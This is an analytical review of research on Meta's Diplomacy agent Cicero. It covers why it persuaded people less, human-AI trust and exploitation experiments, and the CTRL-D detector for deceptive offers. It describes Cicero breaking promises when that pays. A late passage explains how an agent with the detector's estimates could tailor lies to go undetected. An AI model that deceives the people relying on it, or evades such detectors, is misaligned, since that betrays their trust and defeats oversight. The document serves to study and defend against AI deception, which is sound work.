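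People's suggestions may also have been better offers for the recipient. Cicero suggests whichever of a neighbour's plausible moves is best for Cicero, while a person who wants a lasting ally may offer the other player more. The "bait" calculation from *Should I Trust You?* estimates what the recipient would gain from a proposal if the sender kept their promise, so it could show whether people were more generous. If equally generous suggestions from people and Cicero succeeded equally often, warmth would explain little of the gap in persuasion.

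Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to test a version of Cicero against people that sends only messages about moves. This would help show whether Cicero persuaded people less because it lacked rapport or because its messages were incoherent. Removing the other messages should raise its success rate if they were putting people off, but the rate should stay low or fall further if the problem was a lack of rapport. Detecting a rise from 11% to 16% would take about 700 attempts with each version, or 30 games like the original 24, and more if outcomes within a game are similar. That is far more than the researchers planned.

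### People knew that they were dealing with a machine

The people in the 24 games knew beforehand that they would face a program, and they guessed throughout which powers it controlled. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses with the F-score, which combines the precision *P* and recall *R* of each person's guesses:

F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

People's average F-score for identifying Cicero was 0.58 after the first movement turn and rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, so returning players must have averaged more than 0.81. The researchers conclude that people could identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly.

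These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the players were Cicero. A player who labelled all six opponents as Cicero would have perfect recall, and precision equal to Cicero's share of the opponents. Given the mix of players in the 24 games, this strategy would average an F-score between 0.76 and 0.81. Tossing a coin for each opponent would average about 0.55 to 0.58. The scores are therefore consistent with people guessing after the first turn and suspecting nearly everybody by the end.

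The advantage of returning players has a similar weakness. They may have known from earlier games that most of the players were copies of Cicero, and if so, they could raise their score by suspecting more players. First-timers knew only that the game would include a computer and may have looked for just one. Separate figures for precision and recall would show how much of the improvement came from telling Cicero apart from humans.

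General suspicion would not explain why Cicero persuaded people less than people did, because a player who took everybody for a program would discount suggestions from people as well. Players do seem to have treated Cicero differently. They suspected its messages of being lies twice as often as other people's, and they told it more lies. But they may have been reacting to what Cicero wrote, whether or not they had worked out that it was a program.

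To separate the two, researchers have to describe the same partner to people in different ways. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by letting the other cooperate alone. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a program. They correctly told about half of the participants which one they were playing with, and told the rest the opposite.

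People cooperated in 46% of rounds when the partner was really a program and 41% when it was really a person. The program was better at sustaining cooperation because it rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent ones. But believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel that advantage. The belief made no clear difference in the first round, but it lowered cooperation in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far, and the effect did not disappear over 50 rounds. Advising another 190 people before the game that they would do better by treating the program like a human made little difference to how they behaved.

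The size of this effect suggests that a label could explain part of Cicero's deficit but probably not all of it. Ten points is about a fifth of the cooperation that the program received when people took it for a human. If the label had reduced Cicero's successes by a fifth, a speaker as persuasive as a person would have succeeded about 17% of the time instead of 21.1%. The comparison is loose because deciding whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is different from deciding whether to follow a particular suggestion in Diplomacy.

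Labelling a player as a human or an AI does not always affect how people behave. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly contributed to a group that included a program with one of these labels. Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5% of what each person had available to give. But people received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not respond to the program individually. In Diplomacy, as in the two-player experiment, people know who sent each message, so a label could matter more.

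An AI label may also matter less when people are judging an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A reader can weigh an argument about immigration without caring who wrote it, whereas a Diplomacy player who is offered support has to decide whether the sender will return the favour.

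People may have seen little risk in ignoring Cicero's proposals. Cicero did not plan how to reward or punish a player over several turns, and Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people expected it to hold no grudges. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they believed were machines. Testing a version of Cicero that punished broken agreements, as Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents did, would show whether people take a program more seriously when refusing it has consequences.

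The most direct test would repeat the 2019 design in Diplomacy, falsely telling some players that a human neighbour is Cicero and others that a copy of Cicero is human. A weaker test could use the existing records, since players often guessed wrongly who was Cicero. If the label matters, people mistaken for Cicero should have been less persuasive than people recognised as human. Comparing copies of Cicero that players identified with copies they didn't would be less informative, because an incoherent message can both reveal that its sender is a program and fail to persuade.

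### People may resist helping a leader

Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy, so players hurt their own chances when they accept a suggestion that helps the strongest power. If this is why people turned Cicero down, its success rate should fall as it gains supply centres, and people in the lead should also find it harder to persuade others.

Wongkamjan and colleagues show how the average number of centres changed during the games, but not whether success at persuasion changed with it. Cicero averaged more centres than people, but it filled 99 places and won 20 games, so 79 copies finished behind another player. Many of its suggestions must have come from players without a commanding lead. A strong player also has advantages in negotiation, because it has more units to lend and can threaten a neighbour that refuses.

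Cicero's strength may instead have made people more willing to listen to one another. Two people losing ground to several copies of the same program have good reason to coordinate. This would raise people's success rate at persuading each other without lowering Cicero's. It would also fit the earlier finding that people told each other fewer declared lies in these games than in games without Cicero.

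There is no comparable success rate for games played only by people, because Peskov and colleagues did not record players' initial orders in their 2020 games. If people normally persuade each other about 12% of the time, Cicero's 10.9% would be close to normal for people, and the 21.1% would be the figure that needs explaining. A series of human-only games with recorded initial orders would provide the missing rate.

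Researchers could test the effect of a lead by starting games from saved positions in which Cicero is strong, average or weak, and having people play the same positions. This would be better than weakening Cicero's planning system, because that would also change the moves it suggests.

### Too many messages in too little time

In each ten-minute turn, people received about seven messages from copies of Cicero and two or three from other people. A person busy entering orders may read a suggestion and never return to it.

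However, this kind of overload should reduce the success of everyone who writes to a busy player, including other people. It produces a gap only if readers neglect Cicero's messages in particular. They could do so because they recognise the sender as a program, but then the label would explain much of the gap. They could also do so because a single copy of Cicero writes too much, but this is unlikely, because a copy sent each person slightly less than two messages a turn and another person sent slightly more than one.

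Repeating a suggestion doesn't necessarily lower the success rate either. If Cicero suggests the same move twice and the recipient makes it, both attempts can count as successes. Repetition lowers the rate only if Cicero repeats rejected suggestions more often than accepted ones. Counting each suggested move once per turn, however many messages mention it, would remove this effect.

Longer turns would help show whether overload or incoherence made Cicero less persuasive. If players were overloaded, giving them 15 or 20 minutes should raise Cicero's success rate, because they could consider more of its suggestions. Its success rate should fall if incoherence was the problem, since players would have more time to notice contradictions and ask about them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that time pressure had helped hide Cicero's mistakes in the league, where turns lasted five minutes, and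 expected longer negotiations to be harder for it. A second experiment could limit Cicero to the number of messages a person typically sends and leave everything else unchanged.

### A language model from 2022

Later language models write far more coherently than Cicero's and can give reasons for what they propose. If Cicero's language model was the main reason it persuaded people less, then a newer model should persuade them better, even with the same planning system.

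Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence that newer models can persuade better than skilled people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

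The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a conversation about an unrelated subject, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on ratings, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
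| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the 56 debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results were one point better with coaching, a difference that could be due to chance.

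Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write messages of human length at human speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of people and AI models, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

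This result makes it less likely that Cicero's problem was simply too much text, although the listeners in these experiments had only one partner at a time and no orders to write. It also suggests that a newer model would lose much of its advantage in a ten-minute turn, when a player may be writing to as many as six others. But even the restricted models matched coached debaters, who moved people about twice as far as ordinary participants did. Cicero's low success rate therefore does not reflect a general inability of AI to persuade people in short messages.

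However, persuading a rival is different from winning a debate. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost nothing to their partner by changing their minds. In Diplomacy, players compete for the same supply centres, and one may suggest a move because it leaves the other exposed, so a good argument from a rival can be a reason for caution.

The listener is also uncertain about different things in the two tasks. Someone discussing a policy may never have heard most of the facts that the AI presents and usually cannot check them during the conversation. In a Diplomacy negotiation, both players can see the whole board. Before moving to Sweden, Germany needs to know whether England will really support the fleet, and more facts about the map won't settle that. Germany can also ask Russia or France for their view, whereas the listeners in the experiments heard from only one side.

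What counts as success also differs. In a political experiment, a participant who shifts a few points on a 100-point scale raises the average, but a Diplomacy player either makes the suggested move or does not. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one real action, asking people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. But the sum was small, and the charity was not competing with the donor, as another Diplomacy player would be.

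Finally, the speakers were strangers who talked for a median of 14 minutes or less. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is weak evidence against the rapport explanation, because 14 minutes leaves no time to find out whether somebody keeps their word. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not extend to people who know and trust each other, and that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

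A newer language model would probably avoid Cicero's clumsiest messages and give better reasons. Whether rivals would then follow its suggestions more often is unknown, since the later studies of strategy games did not measure this. The best test would keep Cicero's planning system and change only the writer. The messages would come from the 2022 model in some games, a newer model in others, and a person who can see Cicero's plan in the rest. The other players would not know which writer they had. If the person did no better than the 2022 model, the problem would be the suggestions themselves or Cicero's position in the game. If both the person and the newer model did better, the problem would be the 2022 model's writing. If only the person did better, newer models would still lack something that human negotiators have.

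### Why Cicero was hard to persuade

People changed Cicero's plans with only 8.6% of their suggestions, and here its design provides a fairly direct explanation. At the end of a turn, Cicero plays the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*)

The first term, *u*(*a*), is Cicero's expected result from those orders, given its forecast of what the other players will do. In the second term, τ(*a*) is the probability that a human player in Cicero's place would give those orders after the same conversation. If Cicero has just agreed to a move, τ is high for orders that include it, but the weight λ on this term is only 0.003.

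Suppose England asks Cicero, playing Germany, to move to Sweden, and Cicero agrees. A human player would then go to Sweden with a probability of, say, 90%, and would choose a certain alternative with a probability of 1%. The agreement adds

0.003 × log(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.0135

to the value of going to Sweden. If expected results run from 0 to 1, as scores do, Cicero will keep to the agreement only if the alternative is better by less than 1.35 percentage points of the final score. Having said yes is worth something to Cicero, but very little.

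A suggestion can also succeed by changing what Cicero predicts the other player will do. If England promises support, Cicero rates that support as more likely, and Sweden becomes a better move. Even then, Cicero discounts the promise if England would gain from breaking it. To persuade Cicero, a person therefore has to propose a move that benefits Cicero this turn, when helping is also in that person's own interest.

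Many arguments that work on people have little effect on Cicero. An appeal to an old friendship or a threat of revenge next year concerns the relationship between players, which Cicero does not model. A warning about another player is also less useful to Cicero than to a person. Cicero forecasts Russia's moves from the board, recent moves and its own conversation with Russia, so the forecast leaves out a private warning from France that Russia is about to attack.

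Copies of Cicero persuaded it 7.0% of the time, nearly as often as people did, which is consistent with this design. The design also clarifies May's remark that Cicero barely reacts to what others say. Messages do affect its forecasts, and in Bakhtin and colleagues' published examples, a different reply from England led to different French orders. But a message that leaves the expected gains unchanged will rarely change what Cicero does.

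Turning down a suggestion isn't necessarily a failure to cooperate, because Cicero usually planned better than the people advising it and many of their proposals may have been bad for it. Researchers could estimate how much each rejected suggestion would have helped Cicero if the sender had kept their word. If many of them would have helped, that would mean Cicero distrusted people too much.

Cicero's susceptibility to persuasion is also easier to test than a person's, because Meta has published its code. Researchers can restore a position, delete one message and rerun Cicero's planning many times to average out its random choices. Comparing its orders with and without the message would measure the message's effect directly, instead of using a logged plan to estimate what Cicero would otherwise have done. Raising λ in the same positions would show how much of its resistance comes from the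 low weight it gives to its own agreements.

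## What the findings mean for trusting an agent

Trust is a willingness to rely on somebody, and trustworthiness is whether relying on them turns out well. The Trust game is a two-player experiment that measures both. The first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player's choice measures trust, and the second player's measures trustworthiness.

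If the second player shares with probability *p*, handing over the decision is worth 70*p* points on average. It pays if

70*p* > 30, or *p* > 43%

It can make sense to trust a player who cheats half the time, if the gain when they keep their word outweighs the harm when they don't. If betrayal would do more harm or trust would gain less, the player has to be more likely to keep their word for trust to be worthwhile. It can then make sense to distrust a player who nearly always keeps their word.

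In the 24 Diplomacy games, people trusted Cicero less than they trusted human partners who were about as reliable. They suspected its messages twice as often as messages from people and followed its suggestions about half as often. Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but over a whole game, a copy of Cicero broke about as many promises to a person as another person did.

### Suspicion of a stronger player

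People were mostly wrong when they suspected a message was a lie. Broken commitments can account for only a few of the messages they marked as lies.

A strong player can harm others with honest proposals. Suppose Cicero holds 15 supply centres and offers a person a joint attack that will bring the person one centre and Cicero three. Cicero keeps its word and the attack works, which gives Cicero the 18 centres it needs to win. The person loses the game even though they gained the promised centre and nothing Cicero wrote was false.

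Most of the 24 games stopped after 14 movement turns, so few could have ended exactly this way. But the same problem arises whenever a player wants to finish ahead of Cicero rather than just gain centres. Cicero chose its suggestions for its own benefit, so even the deals it honoured probably tended to favour it.

An average rate of broken promises is also a poor guide to how an agent will act when it would gain most from breaking one. Cicero gives its own agreements so little weight that its promises are only about as reliable as its incentive to keep them. A person could sensibly accept its support against a common enemy and still guard the border that Cicero would gain most from crossing.

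Distrusting Cicero altogether put a player at a disadvantage. Each game had two to four people, so a person had at most three human partners, some of them on the other side of the map. A player who refused to deal with any copy of Cicero would often have had to fight alone. Researchers could test whether the suspicion helped by taking each suggestion that a person rejected and estimating how the person would have done by accepting it, given the orders Cicero actually submitted. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

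### Why people lied more to Cicero

People were also less honest with Cicero than with one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges, but none of the published survey statements is about retaliation.

Another possible reason is that people feel less guilty about cheating a machine. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments that help separate the two explanations. Each pair of players met only once, so neither a person nor a machine could retaliate later. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game and role.

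The researchers used three games besides the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both get nothing if both defect. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In Reciprocity, the second player takes a risk for the first without standing to gain from it, and the first then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep everything.

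| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

As first players in the Trust game, the participants trusted the AI as much as they trusted people. As second players, they were much less trustworthy towards the AI than towards people, although they had expected it to cooperate about as often as a person would. At these rates of cooperation, a person who handed the decision to the second player would have earned 53 points on average. An AI that did so would have earned 24, less than the 30 it could have had by ending the game.

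In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner loses points, and the difference in how participants treated human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance. Participants took advantage of the AI when they had something to gain, but the Stag Hunt result suggests they did not want to beat it if that meant losing points themselves. In Reciprocity, those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

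The evidence is strongest for the Trust game. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken come from one-sided tests and would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in two-sided ones. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and Chicken with 636 more people, telling half of them that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker.

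*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) describes a similar pattern. In that experiment, people cooperated about equally often with humans (52%) and AI agents (49%). But people who defected against an AI were more likely than those who defected against a human to do so to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate.

These experiments show that people may cheat a machine more than a person even when neither can retaliate later. Fear of retaliation may still have mattered in Diplomacy, where a victim has the rest of the game to respond. Testing a version of Cicero that punished broken agreements would also help explain why people lied to it. Punishment should reduce lying more if they lied because they expected no consequences than if they lied because they felt no guilt.

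Exploiting a program is not necessarily a moral failing, since the program has no use for points. A person who takes 100 points from it may still be honest with people. The same applies to a person who lies to Cicero, since losing a game does it no harm.

### Where people do not exploit machines

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. As second players in the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese participants shared with a person and 56% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with people 41% of the time and with the AI 42%.

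The ten-point gap in the Trust game could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real gap of 20 points or more. There is stronger evidence that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. This fits the explanation that guilt restrains people, although the researchers had not made any predictions about emotions beforehand. They collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT.

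Talking with an agent may also make people more likely to cooperate with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people in Britain played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, 84% when they could chat once before the game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated with a human partner about eight percentage points less often than with GPT-5.2.

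People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, including promises to GPT-5.2. When cooperation between a person and GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had usually defected first, in 99.6% of cases without conversation and 82% to 95% with conversation. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was the more trustworthy partner.

This contrasts with the lies people told Cicero, but the games reward different behaviour. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who keep cooperating each earn 30 points per round, compared with 17 if both defect. In Diplomacy, one partner eventually has to fall behind. GPT-5.2 also retaliated against defections, often until the end of the game. Retaliation alone cannot have secured cooperation, because GPT-5.2 did the same in the games without conversation, where people cooperated only about half the time.

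Anwar and Georgalos report no sign of the usual reluctance to cooperate with machines once people could talk to them. But their study had no pairs of people who played without talking, so it can't show whether conversation removed a reluctance or these participants never had one.

Their results also suggest that people may trust an agent too much. When players chatted before every round, an estimated 40% of those paired with GPT-5.2 played as if they would cooperate whatever it did, compared with 15% of those paired with a human. The estimate is shaky because, until a betrayal happens, players who would stop cooperating after one look the same as players who would continue. Fewer than one in six rounds with GPT-5.2 could help tell them apart.

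People may also have less reason to treat a machine differently when cheating it would hurt other people. In the group experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, where labelling a player as an AI made no detectable difference, three people and a program each received 100 tokens a round. The researchers multiplied the players' contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally among the four. Each token a person held back therefore left the program and the two other people with 0.375 fewer tokens each, whereas a lie to Cicero can mislead Cicero alone.

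### A detector for offers that look too good

Players need a way to tell which offers are dangerous, since suspecting every offer hurts their play and they are poor at guessing which messages are lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues present CTRL-D, a program for this purpose. It uses the parser to extract the proposed moves from a message, then calculates the bait, the switch and the edge from Cicero's estimates of future results. A small neural network combines these three values with a numerical representation of the message's wording and classifies the message as deceptive or not.

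The program correctly flagged one proposal in which Austria described Germany as "ripe for the taking". Austria offered to support the recipient's move into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, but never gave the promised support. The researchers do not publish the values for this message, so the numbers below are invented. They are each player's expected percentage of the final score.

| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria follows its own plan |
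|---|---|---|
| Recipient accepts | Recipient 20, Austria 17 | Recipient 11, Austria 19 |
| Recipient follows their own plan | Recipient 16, Austria 12 | Recipient 15, Austria 13 |

The bait compares the recipient's results in the column where Austria keeps its promise. The switch compares them in the row where the recipient accepts, and the edge compares Austria's results in the column where it follows its own plan:

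bait = 20 − 16 = 4

switch = 20 − 11 = 9

edge = 19 − 13 = 6

The offer has three warning signs: it is attractive, a betrayal would hurt the recipient badly, and Austria would gain if the recipient fell for it.

The same table can show how much the recipient needs to trust Austria to accept the offer. If Austria keeps its promise with probability *p*, accepting is worth 20*p* + 11(1 − *p*) to the recipient, and refusing is worth 16*p* + 15(1 − *p*). Accepting is better only if *p* is above 50%. A recipient who thinks Austria keeps nine promises in ten should therefore accept, despite the warning signs.

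The bait, switch and edge don't include the difference between what a player gets by breaking its promise and what it gets by keeping it. Austria gets 19 by breaking its promise and 17 by keeping it, so it has a reason to cheat. If keeping the promise were worth 21, Austria would have no such reason, yet all three quantities would stay the same. Adding this difference might help the program distinguish real traps from offers that merely leave the recipient exposed.

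### How well the detector worked

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of them as lies. The program flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with parsing errors corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Program by Peskov and colleagues (2020) | 0.263 | 0.171 |
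| Llama 3.1, comparing promised and predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1, judging the message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |

With so few flagged messages, the true precision could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The program missed three quarters of the lies, mostly because the parser found no proposed moves in them. Correcting the parser's errors by hand raised the number of lies the program caught only from 19 to 24, so better parsing alone would not solve the problem.

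When Llama judged messages directly, it flagged 455 as lies and was right about 43. Picking 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 lies. Llama often treated any difference between a player's message and the orders Cicero predicted as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

The language model was a weak baseline for the new program. The researchers used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was small even when the study came out in 2025. They also gave it Cicero's predicted orders but not the three values, bait, switch and edge. The comparison therefore does not show that Cicero's estimates are necessary, or that a current language model would do badly. A better test would give a newer model the same messages with and without the three values.

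The researchers then ran the program on messages from Meta's much larger collection of games. It flagged 1.4% of them, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of the flags after comparing the senders' promises with their orders. The researchers do not say how many flags the reviewers checked. The published precision of 0.727 could come from 80 correct flags out of 110 or from 8 out of 11, and a figure based on only 11 messages would be very uncertain.

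Even a reliable detector could become useless once deceivers know how it works. An agent with access to the estimates the detector uses could work out which lies would go undetected and adjust its offers accordingly, for instance by making them slightly less attractive. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that research on detecting deception may help future systems hide it.

### Friction

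The researchers want to use the detector to create what they call friction, which means interrupting players who are about to accept a suspicious offer so they can reconsider. The player still makes the decision. When the researchers published the study, they had not yet tested how this affects players' decisions in live games.

In the 24 games, a person received about 134 messages per game. If the program flagged 1.4% of them, the player would see about two prompts, and roughly one in four prompts would be a false alarm. Llama's direct judgements flagged 41% of the messages in the larger collection. At that rate, the player would see about 55 prompts, or four in every ten-minute turn, and most players would probably start to ignore them.

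Because the tool gives few warnings, it also misses many lies. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the games between people, a player would receive six or seven lies per game, and about five would arrive without a warning. A player who took the absence of a warning as a sign of honesty could end up more gullible than one without the tool. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues write that they aimed for high recall, since the purpose is to point out possible deception, but their tool has high precision and low recall.

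The wording of the prompt could matter. In the program's one false alarm, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden against England. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Calling the message a lie would have been wrong and might have led Russia to give up a useful deal, while a description of what Russia stood to lose if Germany broke the promise would have been correct whatever Germany did.

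A prompt of this kind could also cover honest offers that mainly benefit the other player. A player could use Cicero's estimates of how much each side would gain if both kept their promises to decide whether to help a rival who was already ahead. CTRL-D does not cover such offers, because the researchers trained it to recognise lies.

To test friction, researchers could show prompts to randomly chosen players and compare how often players with and without the prompts accepted deceptive and honest offers. Useful prompts would reduce acceptance of deceptive offers without much reducing acceptance of honest ones. If both fell equally, the prompts would only have made people more suspicious in general.

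### From a rival at the table to an assistant

Diplomacy players agree to a game in which others may deceive them, and the people in the 24 games could withdraw at any time. Somebody who asks an assistant for advice has not agreed to be deceived, so a deceptive answer that would be fair play in Diplomacy would be a breach of trust. People asking for advice are also likely to be less guarded than players who expect lies, so the rates of suspicion in these games are a poor guide to how assistants' users behave.

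Every Diplomacy player also knows that Cicero wants to win, whereas a user normally expects an assistant to serve the user's own goals. The main dangers with an assistant are that it makes mistakes or favours somebody else, such as a company that pays for recommendations. Karpus and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that people use for their own purposes from agents that act for somebody else, such as another person's automated car that a cyclist meets in traffic. The Diplomacy findings are more relevant to the second kind, such as a program that negotiates a price for a seller. A buyer can judge its offers as a player would judge Cicero's, by asking whether the seller would gain by breaking a promise and who benefits most if everyone keeps their word.

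Promises about moves are also unusually easy to check in Diplomacy, because a player learns within minutes whether an ally kept them. Financial advice may take years to prove good or bad, and even then the result may be due to luck. Nobody could calculate a rate of broken commitments for such advice, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did for Cicero. Their method would work better for an assistant that carries out tasks. If the assistant says it has cancelled a booking or will not open a certain file, its operator can check this against a log of its actions.

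The rates do not apply to newer assistants, which could be much more or much less reliable than Cicero. The experiments on exploitation are also limited, because the stakes were at most a few dollars and the machine's losses did not hurt any particular person.

Someone whose agent negotiates for them may get a worse deal than they would have got in person. Karpus and colleagues warn that if everybody knows AI systems are cooperative by default, people may find it easier to take advantage of them. In their replications, people kept exploiting the AI in the Trust game even when its earnings went to an institution. A counterpart who knew that a particular human would bear the loss might behave better, but the researchers leave that case to future experiments.
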